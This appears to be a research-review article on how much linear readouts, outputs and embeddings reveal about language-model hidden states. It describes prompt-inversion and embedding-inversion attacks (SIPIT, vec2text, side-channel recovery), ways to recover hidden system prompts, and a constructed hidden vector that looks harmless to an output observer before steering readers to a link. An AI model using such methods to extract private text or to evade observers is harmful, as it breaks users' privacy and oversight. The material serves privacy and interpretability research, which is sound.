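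The difference between k + 1 and 2k + 1 readouts could matter to a safety researcher. With k + 1, the ambiguous states have probability zero under the distribution of prompts we assumed. That doesn't rule out an attacker finding one, because an attacker who searches for an ambiguous prompt isn't drawing from that distribution.

The definition of dimension matters too. The result for 2k + 1 readouts uses the box-counting dimension, which measures how fast the number of covering balls grows as the balls shrink. Barański and colleagues use the Hausdorff dimension, which is never larger and can be much smaller. They describe a set, constructed by Ittai Kan, that has Hausdorff dimension zero, yet every linear map to a space with one dimension fewer than the space containing the set sends some distinct points of the set to the same point. For a similar set in the plane, they show that almost every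 linear readout, used alone, still separates almost all points.

### How many dimensions do hidden states occupy?

Most estimates of a set's dimension compare the distances from each point to its neighbours. TwoNN, a common estimator, uses only the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second nearest. In a set of k dimensions, log(r₂/r₁) averages 1/k, so the estimate is

k = 1/(average of log(r₂/r₁))

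If the second neighbour were always 5% further away than the first, the estimate would be about 20.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) estimated the dimension for six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found it was 1% to 3% of the size of the hidden state. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also found dimensions far below the size of the hidden state in six larger models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

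Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) got a very different answer with another method. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, they took the 1,200 nearest neighbours of a token's input vector and counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the neighbours' variance. In their examples from GPT-2 Medium, whose vectors have 1,024 numbers, the count ranged from 508 to 635. For random points in the same space, it was 611.

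| Assumed dimension | Readouts that separate almost all states | Readouts that separate all states |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (1% of 768) | 9 | 17 |
| 23 (3% of 768) | 24 | 47 |
| 123 (3% of 4,096) | 124 | 247 |
| 508 (lowest example in GPT-2 Medium) | 509 | 1,017 |
| 635 (highest example in GPT-2 Medium) | 636 | 1,024 |

The third row relies on the assumption that Mabrok's percentages also hold for larger models. In the last row, 2k + 1 would be 1,271, but 1,024 independent readouts are enough to determine any vector of 1,024 numbers. Lee and colleagues put little weight on the absolute values, which depend on the number of neighbours and the variance threshold.

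The estimates also depend on the prompts. Baroni and colleagues found the highest values for 100-word passages and lower ones for sentences of 8 to 18 words. Sentences with nested clauses ("the blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting…") had higher values in the middle and later layers than sentences that joined the same clauses with "and". Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, measured the dimension among the token positions within a prompt. It rose when they shuffled the tokens and was higher for text that the model predicted less well. If the same is true across prompts, a number of readouts that is enough for ordinary text could be too few for unusual text.

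A more basic problem is that these estimates don't track the true dimension across layers, even with a constant bias. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that a layer can't increase the true dimension of its inputs if it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, as nearly all network layers do, at least on bounded inputs. Yet estimates usually rise in the early layers. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, found a rise followed by a fall in most of the 28 models they tested on multiple-choice questions. Schulte and Rügamer found a similar rise in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They also show that common estimators fall far below the true dimension when it is high.

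The true dimension of a language model's set of hidden states is zero. There are only countably many prompts, so the hidden states are separate points rather than a continuous surface. The theorem of Barański and colleagues therefore requires only one readout, as does the result for finite lists.

The two descriptions can be useful at different scales. If we could measure with unlimited precision, one readout would be enough to tell the points apart. Realistic errors blur neighbouring points together, so the cloud behaves as if it had many dimensions. An estimate from 10,000 prompts describes the cloud at the typical spacing between those prompts. A readout count based on it is a rough guide at that scale, and the bias makes the count more likely to be too low than too high.

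### Why uniqueness is not enough

Near a crossing in the loop's shadow, two distant parts of the wire cast shadows very close together, so a slight blur is enough to confuse them. The same can happen with 2k + 1 readouts. No two states have exactly the same readouts, but two very different states can have nearly the same ones.

Barański and colleagues quote a theorem that limits the damage. For almost every choice of m linear readouts, with m greater than 2k,

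error in the state ≤ C·(error in the readouts)^β

for some constant C and any β below 1 − 2k/m. For a surface of 23 dimensions and 47 readouts, β must be below 1/47. Making the readouts a million times more accurate then lowers the guaranteed error by a factor of less than 1.4. With 92 readouts the factor approaches 1,000, and with 460 it approaches 250,000. For the smaller count of k + 1 readouts, Barański and colleagues show that in general no guarantee of this form exists.

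Random-projection results give a better guarantee for smooth surfaces. Richard Baraniuk and Michael Wakin proved in 2009 that random readouts roughly preserve all distances on a smooth k-dimensional surface if their number is proportional to k times a logarithmic factor. The error in the reconstructed state is then at most a fixed multiple of the readout error. The logarithmic factor is larger when the surface has more area, bends more sharply, or comes closer to touching itself. Nobody has established these quantities for the states of a large language model. Mabrok argues that states after the first layer behave like a smooth surface, but also cites statistical tests by Robinson and colleagues in which tokens' input vectors did not.

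None of these theorems gives a formula for recovering the state from its readouts. Researchers would instead collect many hidden states, compute their readouts and train a network to map the readouts back to the states. But if an unusual prompt produces a state unlike those in the training set, the network will probably still return a normal-looking state.

### States built from a few features

Many interpretability researchers think that language models represent more features than their states have dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and only a few are active at a time. They call this arrangement superposition. The state is then

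h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

where the f's are feature vectors and at most s of the strengths a₁, …, aₙ are different from zero. Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering such sparse combinations from few measurements.

Suppose only one feature is active and we have two readouts. The first adds up the strengths of all features. The second multiplies each strength by the feature's number before adding them up. If the readings are 5 and 35, their ratio is 7, so feature 7 is active with strength 5. Two readouts are enough whether there are ten features or 16,384. But to tell feature 16,383 from feature 16,384, we would have to know the ratio to about one part in 30,000.

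The method also works only when a single feature is active. If features 6 and 8 are both active with strength 5, the readings are 10 and 70. We would conclude that feature 7 is active with strength 10, and we could not detect the mistake from the two readings.

If a state combines s active features, 2s generic readouts determine it. Suppose two such states gave the same readouts. Their difference would combine at most 2s features, and all its readouts would be zero. The combinations of any given 2s features form a subspace of at most 2s dimensions, where 2s generic readouts are all zero only at the origin, so the two states must be the same. There are finitely many such subspaces, so almost every choice of readouts works for all of them. To recover the features' strengths as well as the state, every set of 2s feature vectors must also be linearly independent.

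With s = 20 and n = 16,384, 40 exact readouts are therefore enough for every state. Because these states form a 20-dimensional set, the result of Barański and colleagues lowers the number to 21 for almost every state. Finding the right state from these readouts is much harder. There are about 8 × 10⁶⁵ ways to choose 20 features out of 16,384, which is too many to try.

The usual method instead looks for the strengths that fit the readouts and have the smallest sum of absolute values, which a computer can find efficiently. Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, and independently David Donoho, developed the theory of this method in 2006. It shows that a number of random readouts proportional to s·log(n/s) is enough, even when they contain some noise. In the example, s·ln(n/s) is 134. A later bound by Chandrasekaran, Recht, Parrilo and Willsky supplies the constant for exact readouts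 with normally distributed weights:

2s·ln(n/s) + 5s/4 + 1 = 295

Noisy readouts require somewhat more. For a state of 4,096 numbers, 295 readouts are about 7% of the number of dimensions.

This figure applies to readouts that weight the feature strengths independently at random. Probes on a hidden state can measure the strengths only through the feature vectors, so features with similar vectors produce similar readings. If two feature vectors have a cosine of 0.99, they are hard to tell apart once there is noise, even from the complete state. Confusing them barely changes the reconstructed state, but it can make the list of active features wrong, which matters to a researcher who wants to know whether "deception" was active.

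The calculation also assumes that we know all n feature vectors. Researchers usually get them by training a sparse autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same model and data, changing only the random initial weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one of Llama 3 8B's feed-forward networks, the runs shared only 30% of their features. They saw the same instability in three language models, at several layers and with two datasets. It was worse for TopK autoencoders, a leading design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, than for an older design that penalises total feature strength.

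Paulo and Belrose conclude that the set of features an autoencoder learns is a useful way to break up the state, but not a complete list of what the model uses. This matters for compressed sensing because sparsity depends on the chosen features. In a plane, the state (5, 5) combines two features if the feature vectors point along the axes, but only one if they point along the diagonals. Two autoencoders could therefore give different values of s for the same state, and different lists of active features for the same readouts.

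The two lists may still add up to nearly the same vector. A laboratory with access to full hidden states can check this by setting some states aside, reconstructing them from their readouts with each set of features, and comparing the results. Agreement between the vectors would support the reconstruction, but it would not show that either list of features is correct.

### Following one readout over time

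Repeated readings from one sensor can replace many sensors if the state changes between readings. Suppose an object moves at a constant speed and we measure only its position. If the readings are 3 and then 5, its velocity is 2 per time step. If we measured only the velocity, we couldn't work out the object's position from any number of readings.

Control engineers call a system observable if its outputs over time determine its initial state. In a linear system, the state changes by h(t + 1) = A·h(t), and a probe with weights w gives the reading w·h(t). The reading after t steps equals the score that a probe with weights (Aᵀ)ᵗw would give on the initial state, so each new reading acts as a new probe. The system is observable exactly when these weight vectors span all d dimensions, and checking the first d vectors is enough to tell whether they do.

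Floris Takens proved the original embedding theorem for nonlinear systems in 1981, and Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli extended it. If the states move within a set of k dimensions, more than 2k successive values of one typical readout usually distinguish all of them. *Invariant Measures in Time-Delay Coordinates for Unique Dynamical System Identification* (Botvinick-Greenhouse, Martin and Yang, 2025) uses the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Its long-run states fill a set of about two dimensions, so five successive readings are enough to distinguish them. In the probabilistic version of the theorem by Barański and colleagues, three are enough for almost all states.

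These theorems require that the system doesn't repeat itself too much. A state that never changes gives the same reading every time, so a hundred readings contain no more information than one. The theorems also allow small adjustments to the readout, but researchers often can't change theirs. Navarrete and Viswanath prove a version that keeps the readout fixed and adjusts the system's rules instead. Their proof requires at least 4k + 2 readings, or ten for a two-dimensional set, although they suspect that 2k + 1 are enough.

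Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) applied observability to language models in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*. They treat the last c tokens, the model's context window, as the state of the system. Each new token enters at the end of the window and pushes out the oldest. An observer who has seen the model write t tokens therefore knows the last t entries of the window. After c tokens, the observer knows the whole window and, with the model's weights, can compute every hidden state that depends only on it.

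This theorem applies only after the output has pushed the prompt out of the context window, so it doesn't recover an unseen prompt. With a window of 100,000 tokens, the observer would have to wait for 100,000 tokens of output. If the observer can also see the prompt, the whole window is visible from the start.

The result fails if something the observer can't see stays in the window. Companies often put a hidden system prompt there, and it stays while the rest of the text moves on. The result can also fail if the model feeds a vector back into itself instead of a token. Liu and colleagues prove that some models of this kind are unobservable, but they don't prove it for all of them.

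The experiments used hidden inputs in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, with the model always choosing its most probable token. The first test put one of 100 possible hidden tokens before a visible prompt and compared up to 100 tokens of output. In the second, the hidden input was the average of ten token vectors. In the third, it was a simple memory that combined the vectors of the model's top candidates for the latest token. The observer didn't know how many candidates, from 1 to 20, the memory included. The table shows the largest share of hidden inputs or settings that led to identical text.

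| Hidden input | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 35% | 20% |
| Average of ten token vectors | 70% | 15% |
| Memory of the latest output | 80% | 30% |

The first row also shows that output can have more than enough capacity to distinguish hidden tokens and still fail to do so. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so 100 tokens of output could carry about 1,560 bits, while telling 100 hidden tokens apart takes only 6.6 bits. Yet up to 35 of the hidden tokens led to the same text, because swapping one of those 35 for another never changed the top-ranked output token.

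A well-chosen visible prompt can make the hidden input easier to detect. Liu and colleagues optimised a prompt for GPT-2 so that different hidden tokens would lead to different outputs. With 1,000 possible hidden tokens, the largest group that produced identical text fell to about 1% of them. The optimised prompt was a single vector rather than a real word, so a user couldn't type it.

The owner of a model can also do the opposite and optimise a hidden vector to produce the same text as a different one. For LLaMA-2-7B, Liu and colleagues constructed a hidden vector that produced the same answer as a harmless one for a full sentence. After that sentence, the harmless version continued normally, while the other told the reader to visit a link. An observer who saw only the text could not have known which vector was in use until the answers differed. Exact logprobs might have revealed a difference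 earlier, because the optimisation made the probabilities similar but not necessarily identical.

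## Does a hidden state or embedding determine the text behind it?

In theory, for nearly every setting of a transformer's weights, no two prompts produce exactly the same hidden state at the last token, so this one vector determines the whole prompt. Anyone who has the model's weights and the hidden states at every position can recover the prompt exactly, often within minutes. But from the last state alone, one recent method recovers only about half the words of a 16-token text.

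Here we know every number in the vector and want to find the text that produced it, which is the reverse of reconstructing a state from readouts. The same question arises for text embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to represent documents. In a November 2026 test, an attack recovered between 6% and 47% of short texts word for word, depending on the embedding model and the kind of text. Some of these recoveries may have been good guesses.

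### Why two prompts almost never share a state

Some parts of a transformer discard information. Normalisation, for example, removes a vector's length. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that transformers are therefore not invertible if the input can be any list of vectors, but are invertible if the input is limited to real tokens. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length can receive only finitely many prompts, and their states can differ along thousands of dimensions.

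Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts produce different last-token states in models that process text from left to right, such as GPT and Llama. This holds with probability one for all prompts the model can accept, provided that its initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution and it is trained for a finite number of gradient-descent steps.

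To follow the proof, take two prompts s and s′, and let θ stand for all the model's weights. Write D(θ) for the squared distance between the two last-token states r:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide, meaning that they share a state, exactly when D(θ) = 0. The argument has four steps:

- D is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it exactly around every point. This holds because the model combines only functions of this kind, such as polynomials, exponentials and smooth activation functions.
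- A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random choice of weights has no chance of hitting.
- D is not zero everywhere, because we can find one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. If they differ in the last token, we switch off the layers so that the last state is just that token's embedding plus its position. If they differ earlier, we set one attention head to copy information from the first difference to the last position.
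- There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so all their collision sets together still have measure zero.

A simple example shows why the first step matters. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and two prompts give the states θ³ and 3θ. These states are equal only at θ = 0 and θ = ±√3, and a random θ is almost surely none of these values. But if the states were 0 and max(0, θ), they would be equal for every negative θ. Because max(0, θ) is ReLU, a common activation function in older networks, the theorem assumes smoother activation functions such as GELU.

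Training could still cause collisions if it moved many different weight settings to the same few. For example, with one weight θ and the loss θ²/2, a gradient step of size 1 moves every θ to zero. Nikolaou and colleagues show that steps smaller than 1 can't do this to a transformer. Outside a set of measure zero, each step only stretches and bends the space of weights, so it can't move a region with volume into the measure-zero set where prompts collide.

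### What the theorem leaves open

Someone can still deliberately build a collision by giving two tokens identical embedding vectors. Prompts that differ only in which of the two tokens they use then share every hidden state.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer. For each layer, either some pair of prompts collides under every setting of the weights, or almost no setting causes any collision. The proof doesn't cover several common practices, including gradient clipping and training in low-precision arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts models would also need an extra argument, because the hard choice of which few sub-networks process each token isn't analytic.

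Real computers round each number, so some very long prompts must share a stored state, as the bit count in the previous section showed.

The theorem also doesn't establish how far apart two states are. A difference in the thousandth decimal place would satisfy it, but nobody could measure that.

### How far apart are the states?

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed text collection, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs per model. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions. The table shows the smallest distance in each model.

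| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit weights | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The separation margin of a set of prompts is the smallest distance between any two of their states. Von Strauss proves that the states remain distinct if each moves by less than half this margin. Errors of half the margin or more could bring the two closest states together at their midpoint.

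For the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, half the margin is 0.0005. Spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, that allows an error of only about 0.000008 in each. The last layer allows about 0.005. Part of this difference arises because the vectors get longer with depth. When von Strauss divided the distances by the vectors' average length, the results were roughly stable across layers.

Random samples contain few prompts that are nearly the same, and these should be the hardest to tell apart. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every token in the vocabulary to each of them. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave about 343 billion pairs that differed only in the last token, again without a collision. (They report the same number of pairs for GPT-2 Small, but its smaller vocabulary gives far fewer.)

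A long prompt with one early word changed is probably a harder case, because the last state must still reflect that word after all the later ones. The changed word could trigger a hidden behaviour. The test with added tokens doesn't cover this case, and a random sample is unlikely to include it.

Von Strauss tried to measure how much a state moves for each changed token. The lower-Lipschitz constant (also called co-Lipschitz) is the smallest value, over all pairs of prompts, of

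distance between the two states / number of positions at which the prompts differ

Von Strauss estimated it for Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion, using 50,000 random pairs of prompts per layer. Von Strauss used the first percentile rather than the minimum to limit the effect of outliers. The estimate fell as prompts got longer, especially in the larger models, and von Strauss suggests that models compress long prompts slightly more.

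But part of the fall probably comes from how the constant is defined. Two random texts differ at nearly every position, so we divide the distance between their states by almost 512 for texts of 512 tokens, but by almost 16 for texts of 16 tokens. If the states of unrelated texts are about equally far apart at both lengths, the constant falls by a factor of about 32, even if the model reacts just as strongly to a single changed token. The distances between neighbouring states, relative to the states' norms, hardly changed with prompt length. Researchers would have to compare prompts that differ in one token to learn whether such a change has less effect in longer prompts.

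### Rounding the weights and rounding the states

Companies often round a model's weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with rounded weights. In the three models they compared with full-precision versions, the smallest distance between final states grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5.

Von Strauss rounded the hidden states but not the weights. At 8 bits, no two prompts had the same state. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts had matching states in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

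Rounding the weights only changes which function the model computes, while rounding the states can merge its results. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 0.3127. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, it gives 0.6254, 0.9381 and 1.2508. If we round the weight to 0.3, the results become 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, which are still different. If we round the results to whole numbers, all three become 1. (The theorem doesn't guarantee the first outcome, because rounded weights form a set of measure zero. That models with rounded weights keep prompts apart is an experimental finding.)

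We can also calculate how much rounding of the states is safe. Rounding moves each coordinate by at most half a step, so it moves a state of d numbers by at most √d/2 steps. No two states can merge if this is less than half the separation margin, which means that

step < margin/√d

For the final states of Llama-3.1-8B, with a margin of 0.620 and √d = 64, the formula requires a step below 0.0097. Larger steps are often harmless, because the formula assumes the worst case, in which rounding pushes the two closest states straight towards each other. Von Strauss reports that 4-bit rounding violated the condition in the deeper layers, where the collisions occurred, and that 8-bit rounding was consistent with it. The margins in this check were first percentiles too, so they don't strictly guarantee anything about the closest prompts.

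The collisions also depend on how the states are rounded. Von Strauss used one step size for each layer and based it on the largest number in any state. If that number is 15, the 4-bit step is 2, and every coordinate between −1 and 1 becomes 0. A separate step size for each coordinate would probably have kept more prompts distinct.

### Recovering a prompt token by token

In a left-to-right model, the state at position 3 depends only on the first three tokens, so someone who knows the first two only has to find the third. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses this to recover a prompt from the model's weights and the states at every position in one layer.

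1. Run the model on single tokens until one of them reproduces the observed state at position 1. This is the first token.
2. Keep that token and try different second tokens until one reproduces the state at position 2.
3. Continue in the same way to the end of the prompt.

For 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256, this takes at most about 2.6 million trials, whereas there are about 10¹⁰² possible prompts of that length. SIPIT usually needs far fewer trials because it uses gradient descent to choose the order in which it tries tokens. It searches for an input vector that would produce the observed state, and at each step it tries the nearest token it hasn't ruled out.

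SIPIT can handle some error in the states. After a given prefix, each possible next token leads to a different state. If the error is less than half the smallest distance between any two of these states, only the right token's state is that close to the observed one.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT in GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, about ten of which were random strings. It recovered all 100 exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took 65 minutes. An older gradient method, which doesn't search token by token, recovered none of the prompts.

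SIPIT also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. Nikolaou and colleagues present this as evidence that the method is robust to noise. But if they computed both the candidate and observed states with the same 4-bit model, the states would match as well as in any other model, and the test would give little evidence of how the method handles errors in the states.

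*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that predates SIPIT and also works token by token, but tries tokens in order of likelihood under a language model. This reduced the average search from half the vocabulary to about 100 tokens. The attack accepts any token whose state is within a set distance of the observed one, because the same prompt can give slightly different states on different machines. These differences arise because the result of adding rounded numbers depends on the order of addition.

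They tested 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens at six layers. The attack recovered every prompt from Gemma-2-2B and between 99.7% and 100% from Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer. The rare errors occurred mainly where the text was unexpected, as in "the price price was high". In those cases, the attack accepted a likely but wrong token before it reached the right one. Searching the whole vocabulary would have avoided this but required more computation.

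In July 2026, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower variant on GPT-2 Small. Like SIPIT, it looks for an input vector that reproduces the state at each position, but it converts the vector into a token only once, at the end of the search. They compared the methods on the same 100 prompts of ten tokens:

| Method | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
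|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, standard settings | 73% | 17.8 |
| Gradient search, thorough settings | 96% | 30.6 |
| SIPIT | 100% | 0.65 |

In larger samples, the standard settings recovered 66.9% of the prompts and the thorough settings recovered 97.5%. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the gain to checking up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000. But the thorough settings also allowed twice as many search steps, and the longer search already recovered about 84% with only 2,000 nearby tokens.

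Most failures involved very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. The embeddings of these tokens lie close together, so a small error in the vector is enough to produce the wrong one. Names, digits and technical terms caused few errors, and the authors suggest that random passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary prose.

Słowikowski and Majewski also found that an attacker can check a recovered prompt without knowing the original, by running it through the model and comparing the resulting states with the observed ones. The correct prompt reproduced the observed states almost perfectly. A single wrong token raised the total error by about ten orders of magnitude by the end of the prompt, because it also changed every later state.

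### When only the last state is available

All these methods need the states at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues note that the last state is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. But in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) describes SIPIT as if it needed only the last state.

An attacker who has a list of possible prompts can easily use the last state to find the right one, by running each candidate through the model and picking the one whose state is closest. Bell tested this attack on states from the middle layer of Mistral-7B, with 500 candidates and noise added to the state. With ordinary noise, the attacker picked the right prompt more than 90% of the time. Noise aimed at the directions in which prompts differ most reduced this to 7% when the attacker used plain distances, and did little harm to the model's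 predictions. But an attacker who knew how the noise was distributed could ignore the noisy directions and was right every time.

Bell tried 1,536 noise designs on various models, and none gave even moderate privacy while keeping the state moderately useful. A design that stopped the attack adds the most noise to the coordinates that matter least for the prediction. It also stopped a trained inverter that uses the states at all positions. Without noise, this inverter recovered 94% of prompts from GPT-2 exactly.

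Without a list of candidates, an attacker can't build up the prompt token by token, because the last state can't be used to check the first token separately. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a network for this case in *Rep2Text*. It converts a last-token state into a series of vectors, which a second language model processes as if they were words and uses to write out the text. They trained the network on 640,000 passages from Wikipedia and tested it on 1,000 others, each 16 tokens long.

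The word overlap between the recovered and original texts was 0.46 to 0.64 for states from four models, where 1 means all the words match. Topic scores were higher, at 0.86 to 0.92. Word overlap fell for longer texts, while the general meaning was better preserved. Zhao and colleagues describe the last state as an information bottleneck. If the theorem applies, the exact state still encodes the missing words, but in differences too small for this network to use.

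*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a similar network, trained on 2.68 million prompts, that recovers a prompt's meaning from a single state of Llama 3.2 1B. The attackers first estimate that state from electromagnetic measurements of the device. Neither approach achieves the exact recovery that Nikolaou and colleagues left as an open problem.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) ran into the same difficulty with a different readout in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They extended the theorem from hidden states to output probabilities and showed that a model's answers, if there are enough of them, identify the hidden system prompt that produced them. A model instructed to love a certain animal, such as cats, had written 10,000 continuations of number sequences, and they then tried to recover the instruction from the numbers.

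The SALVE method found prompts that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, though not in the original words. The table shows how well different prompts predicted the numbers; lower loss is better.

| Prompt | Loss | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| The true instruction | 0.410 | – |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| PGD, an older search method | 0.461 | 0 of 20 |
| No prompt | 0.523 | – |

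PGD produced strings of unrelated words and symbols that closed more than half the gap between no prompt and the true instruction without naming the animal. Although only the true prompt fits perfectly, quite different texts can fit fairly well, so a good fit alone doesn't show that a recovered text is close to the original.

### From text embeddings back to text

A text embedding represents a whole passage as one vector. Many embedding models don't read from left to right, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Many attacks on these models rely on trained inverters, and so does recovering prompts from logprobs.

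Morris and colleagues introduced the best-known attack, vec2text, in 2023. One network takes the embedding and generates a first guess at the text. The attacker computes the embedding of that guess. A second network, the corrector, takes the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and generates a better guess. The attacker repeats the correction up to 50 times. A version with beam search keeps several guesses at each step.

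*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments with the original trained networks. The table shows how many 32-token texts each study recovered word for word from GTR-base, an open embedding model.

| Correction steps | 2023 study | 2025 reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 1% |
| 20 | 40% | 58% |
| 50 | 41% | 59% |
| 50, with beam search | 92% | 94% |

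The inverter's first guess was almost never right, so it succeeded by comparing embeddings and correcting the guess. In both studies, it recovered only 8% of texts of about 81 tokens from OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings. Its success also depends on the length of the texts it was trained on. A version that Morris and colleagues trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 5% of 32-token texts, while their version for short texts recovered 61%.

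Seputis and colleagues also rounded the embeddings to 8 bits. Search worked as well as before, but the quality of the recovered text fell sharply. On one dataset, the BLEU score, which measures matching word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, dropped from 59 to 19. The networks that recover the text had been trained on unrounded vectors, so the drop doesn't show that different texts now share an embedding. An attacker could train new networks on rounded vectors.

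Later attacks need less preparation than vec2text, which learns from a large collection of texts and their embeddings. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, compare several of them:

- TEIA doesn't need access to the embedding model. It trains a substitute for the model on a small set of leaked texts and their embeddings.
- ALGEN learns a linear map from the victim's embeddings to those of another model, for which the attacker already has an inverter.
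- ZSInvert needs no training. A general language model proposes texts, and the search keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target.
- Zero2Text also works without leaked texts. It learns a linear map between the two embedding spaces while the attack is running.

Some inverters also work from a model's ordinary written replies. According to *PTP* (2026), one such method, output-to-prompt, mostly recovers a prompt's meaning rather than its exact tokens.

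In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026), Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text for two commercial embedding models, one from OpenAI and one from Mistral, and compared both models with GTR-base. They used 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long, and at most five correction steps without beam search. The table shows the share of texts they recovered word for word, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

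| Kind of text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The GTR-base rates are far below the 92% reported in 2023, but the texts and search settings were different. The study used a single training run per model, so small differences between the rates mean little. OpenAI's embeddings are the longest (1,536 numbers, against 1,024 for Mistral and 768 for GTR-base), but the models also differ in other ways, so the study can't show whether length made the embeddings easier to invert.

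### How much of the text comes from the inverter?

The health-related instructions had the highest rates for all three models. Elaasar and Lopes, who selected these instructions by keywords such as "symptom" and "treatment", suggest that repeated phrases like "What are the symptoms of…" may have helped. An inverter that has learned common phrasing can fill in such a phrase without recovering it from the vector.

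By Bayes's rule, the probability of a text given its embedding depends on two factors:

P(text | embedding) ∝ P(embedding | text) × P(text)

If every text has its own embedding, an unlimited search using the exact vector would rule out every wrong text, however common. A trained inverter can't use every digit of the vector, so many texts fit about equally well, and it tends to output the most common one.

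Suppose an inverter can extract from the vector only that a text asks about flu symptoms, and 70% of such texts read "What are the symptoms of the flu?" If it always outputs that sentence, it will recover 70% of them word for word. For the other 30%, its output will be just as fluent but won't match the text.

Some simple controls can show how much an inverter relies on the vector:

- Replace the embedding with an average or blank vector. Anything the inverter still gets right comes from its training data.
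- Give it the embedding of a different text, but score the answer against the original. If the score hardly drops, the vector contributed little.
- Look up the training text with the closest embedding. If the inverter does no better than this, it may only be finding similar texts.

Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they ran none of these controls. Their recovered prose scored above 87 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, but without a control we can't tell how much of that similarity the inverter would have achieved anyway. Zhao and colleagues did test whether their own inverter's text matched the state it came from, and they conclude that recovery relies mainly on the state.

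Unpredictable text is another good test. Seputis and colleagues gave vec2text the ada-002 embeddings of leaked passwords. It recovered 36% of the easy ones, such as "mafia4", 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, which averaged about 11 tokens. Knowing how people write helps little with a hard password, so most of the information used to recover that 4% probably came from the embedding. We would expect the rates to fall this way if vec2text relies partly on familiar patterns. SIPIT recovered random strings of tokens as reliably as sentences, because it uses no training data and accepts only tokens that reproduce the observed hidden state.

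An attacker can also compute the embedding of the recovered text and compare it with the target embedding, but only a nearly perfect match is strong evidence that the text is exactly right. In the test with 81-token texts, the average cosine similarity between the two embeddings was 0.99, although 92% of the recovered texts contained at least one error.

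## Is a description of a hidden state in words the only one that fits?

No, different descriptions can fit the same hidden state about equally well. In August 2026, researchers trained two systems to describe the same model's hidden states in words. When a second network turned the descriptions back into vectors, the two systems scored 0.70 and 0.68 out of 1. But an AI judge rated 7.6% of the claims in one system's descriptions as true, and only 0.7% in the other's.

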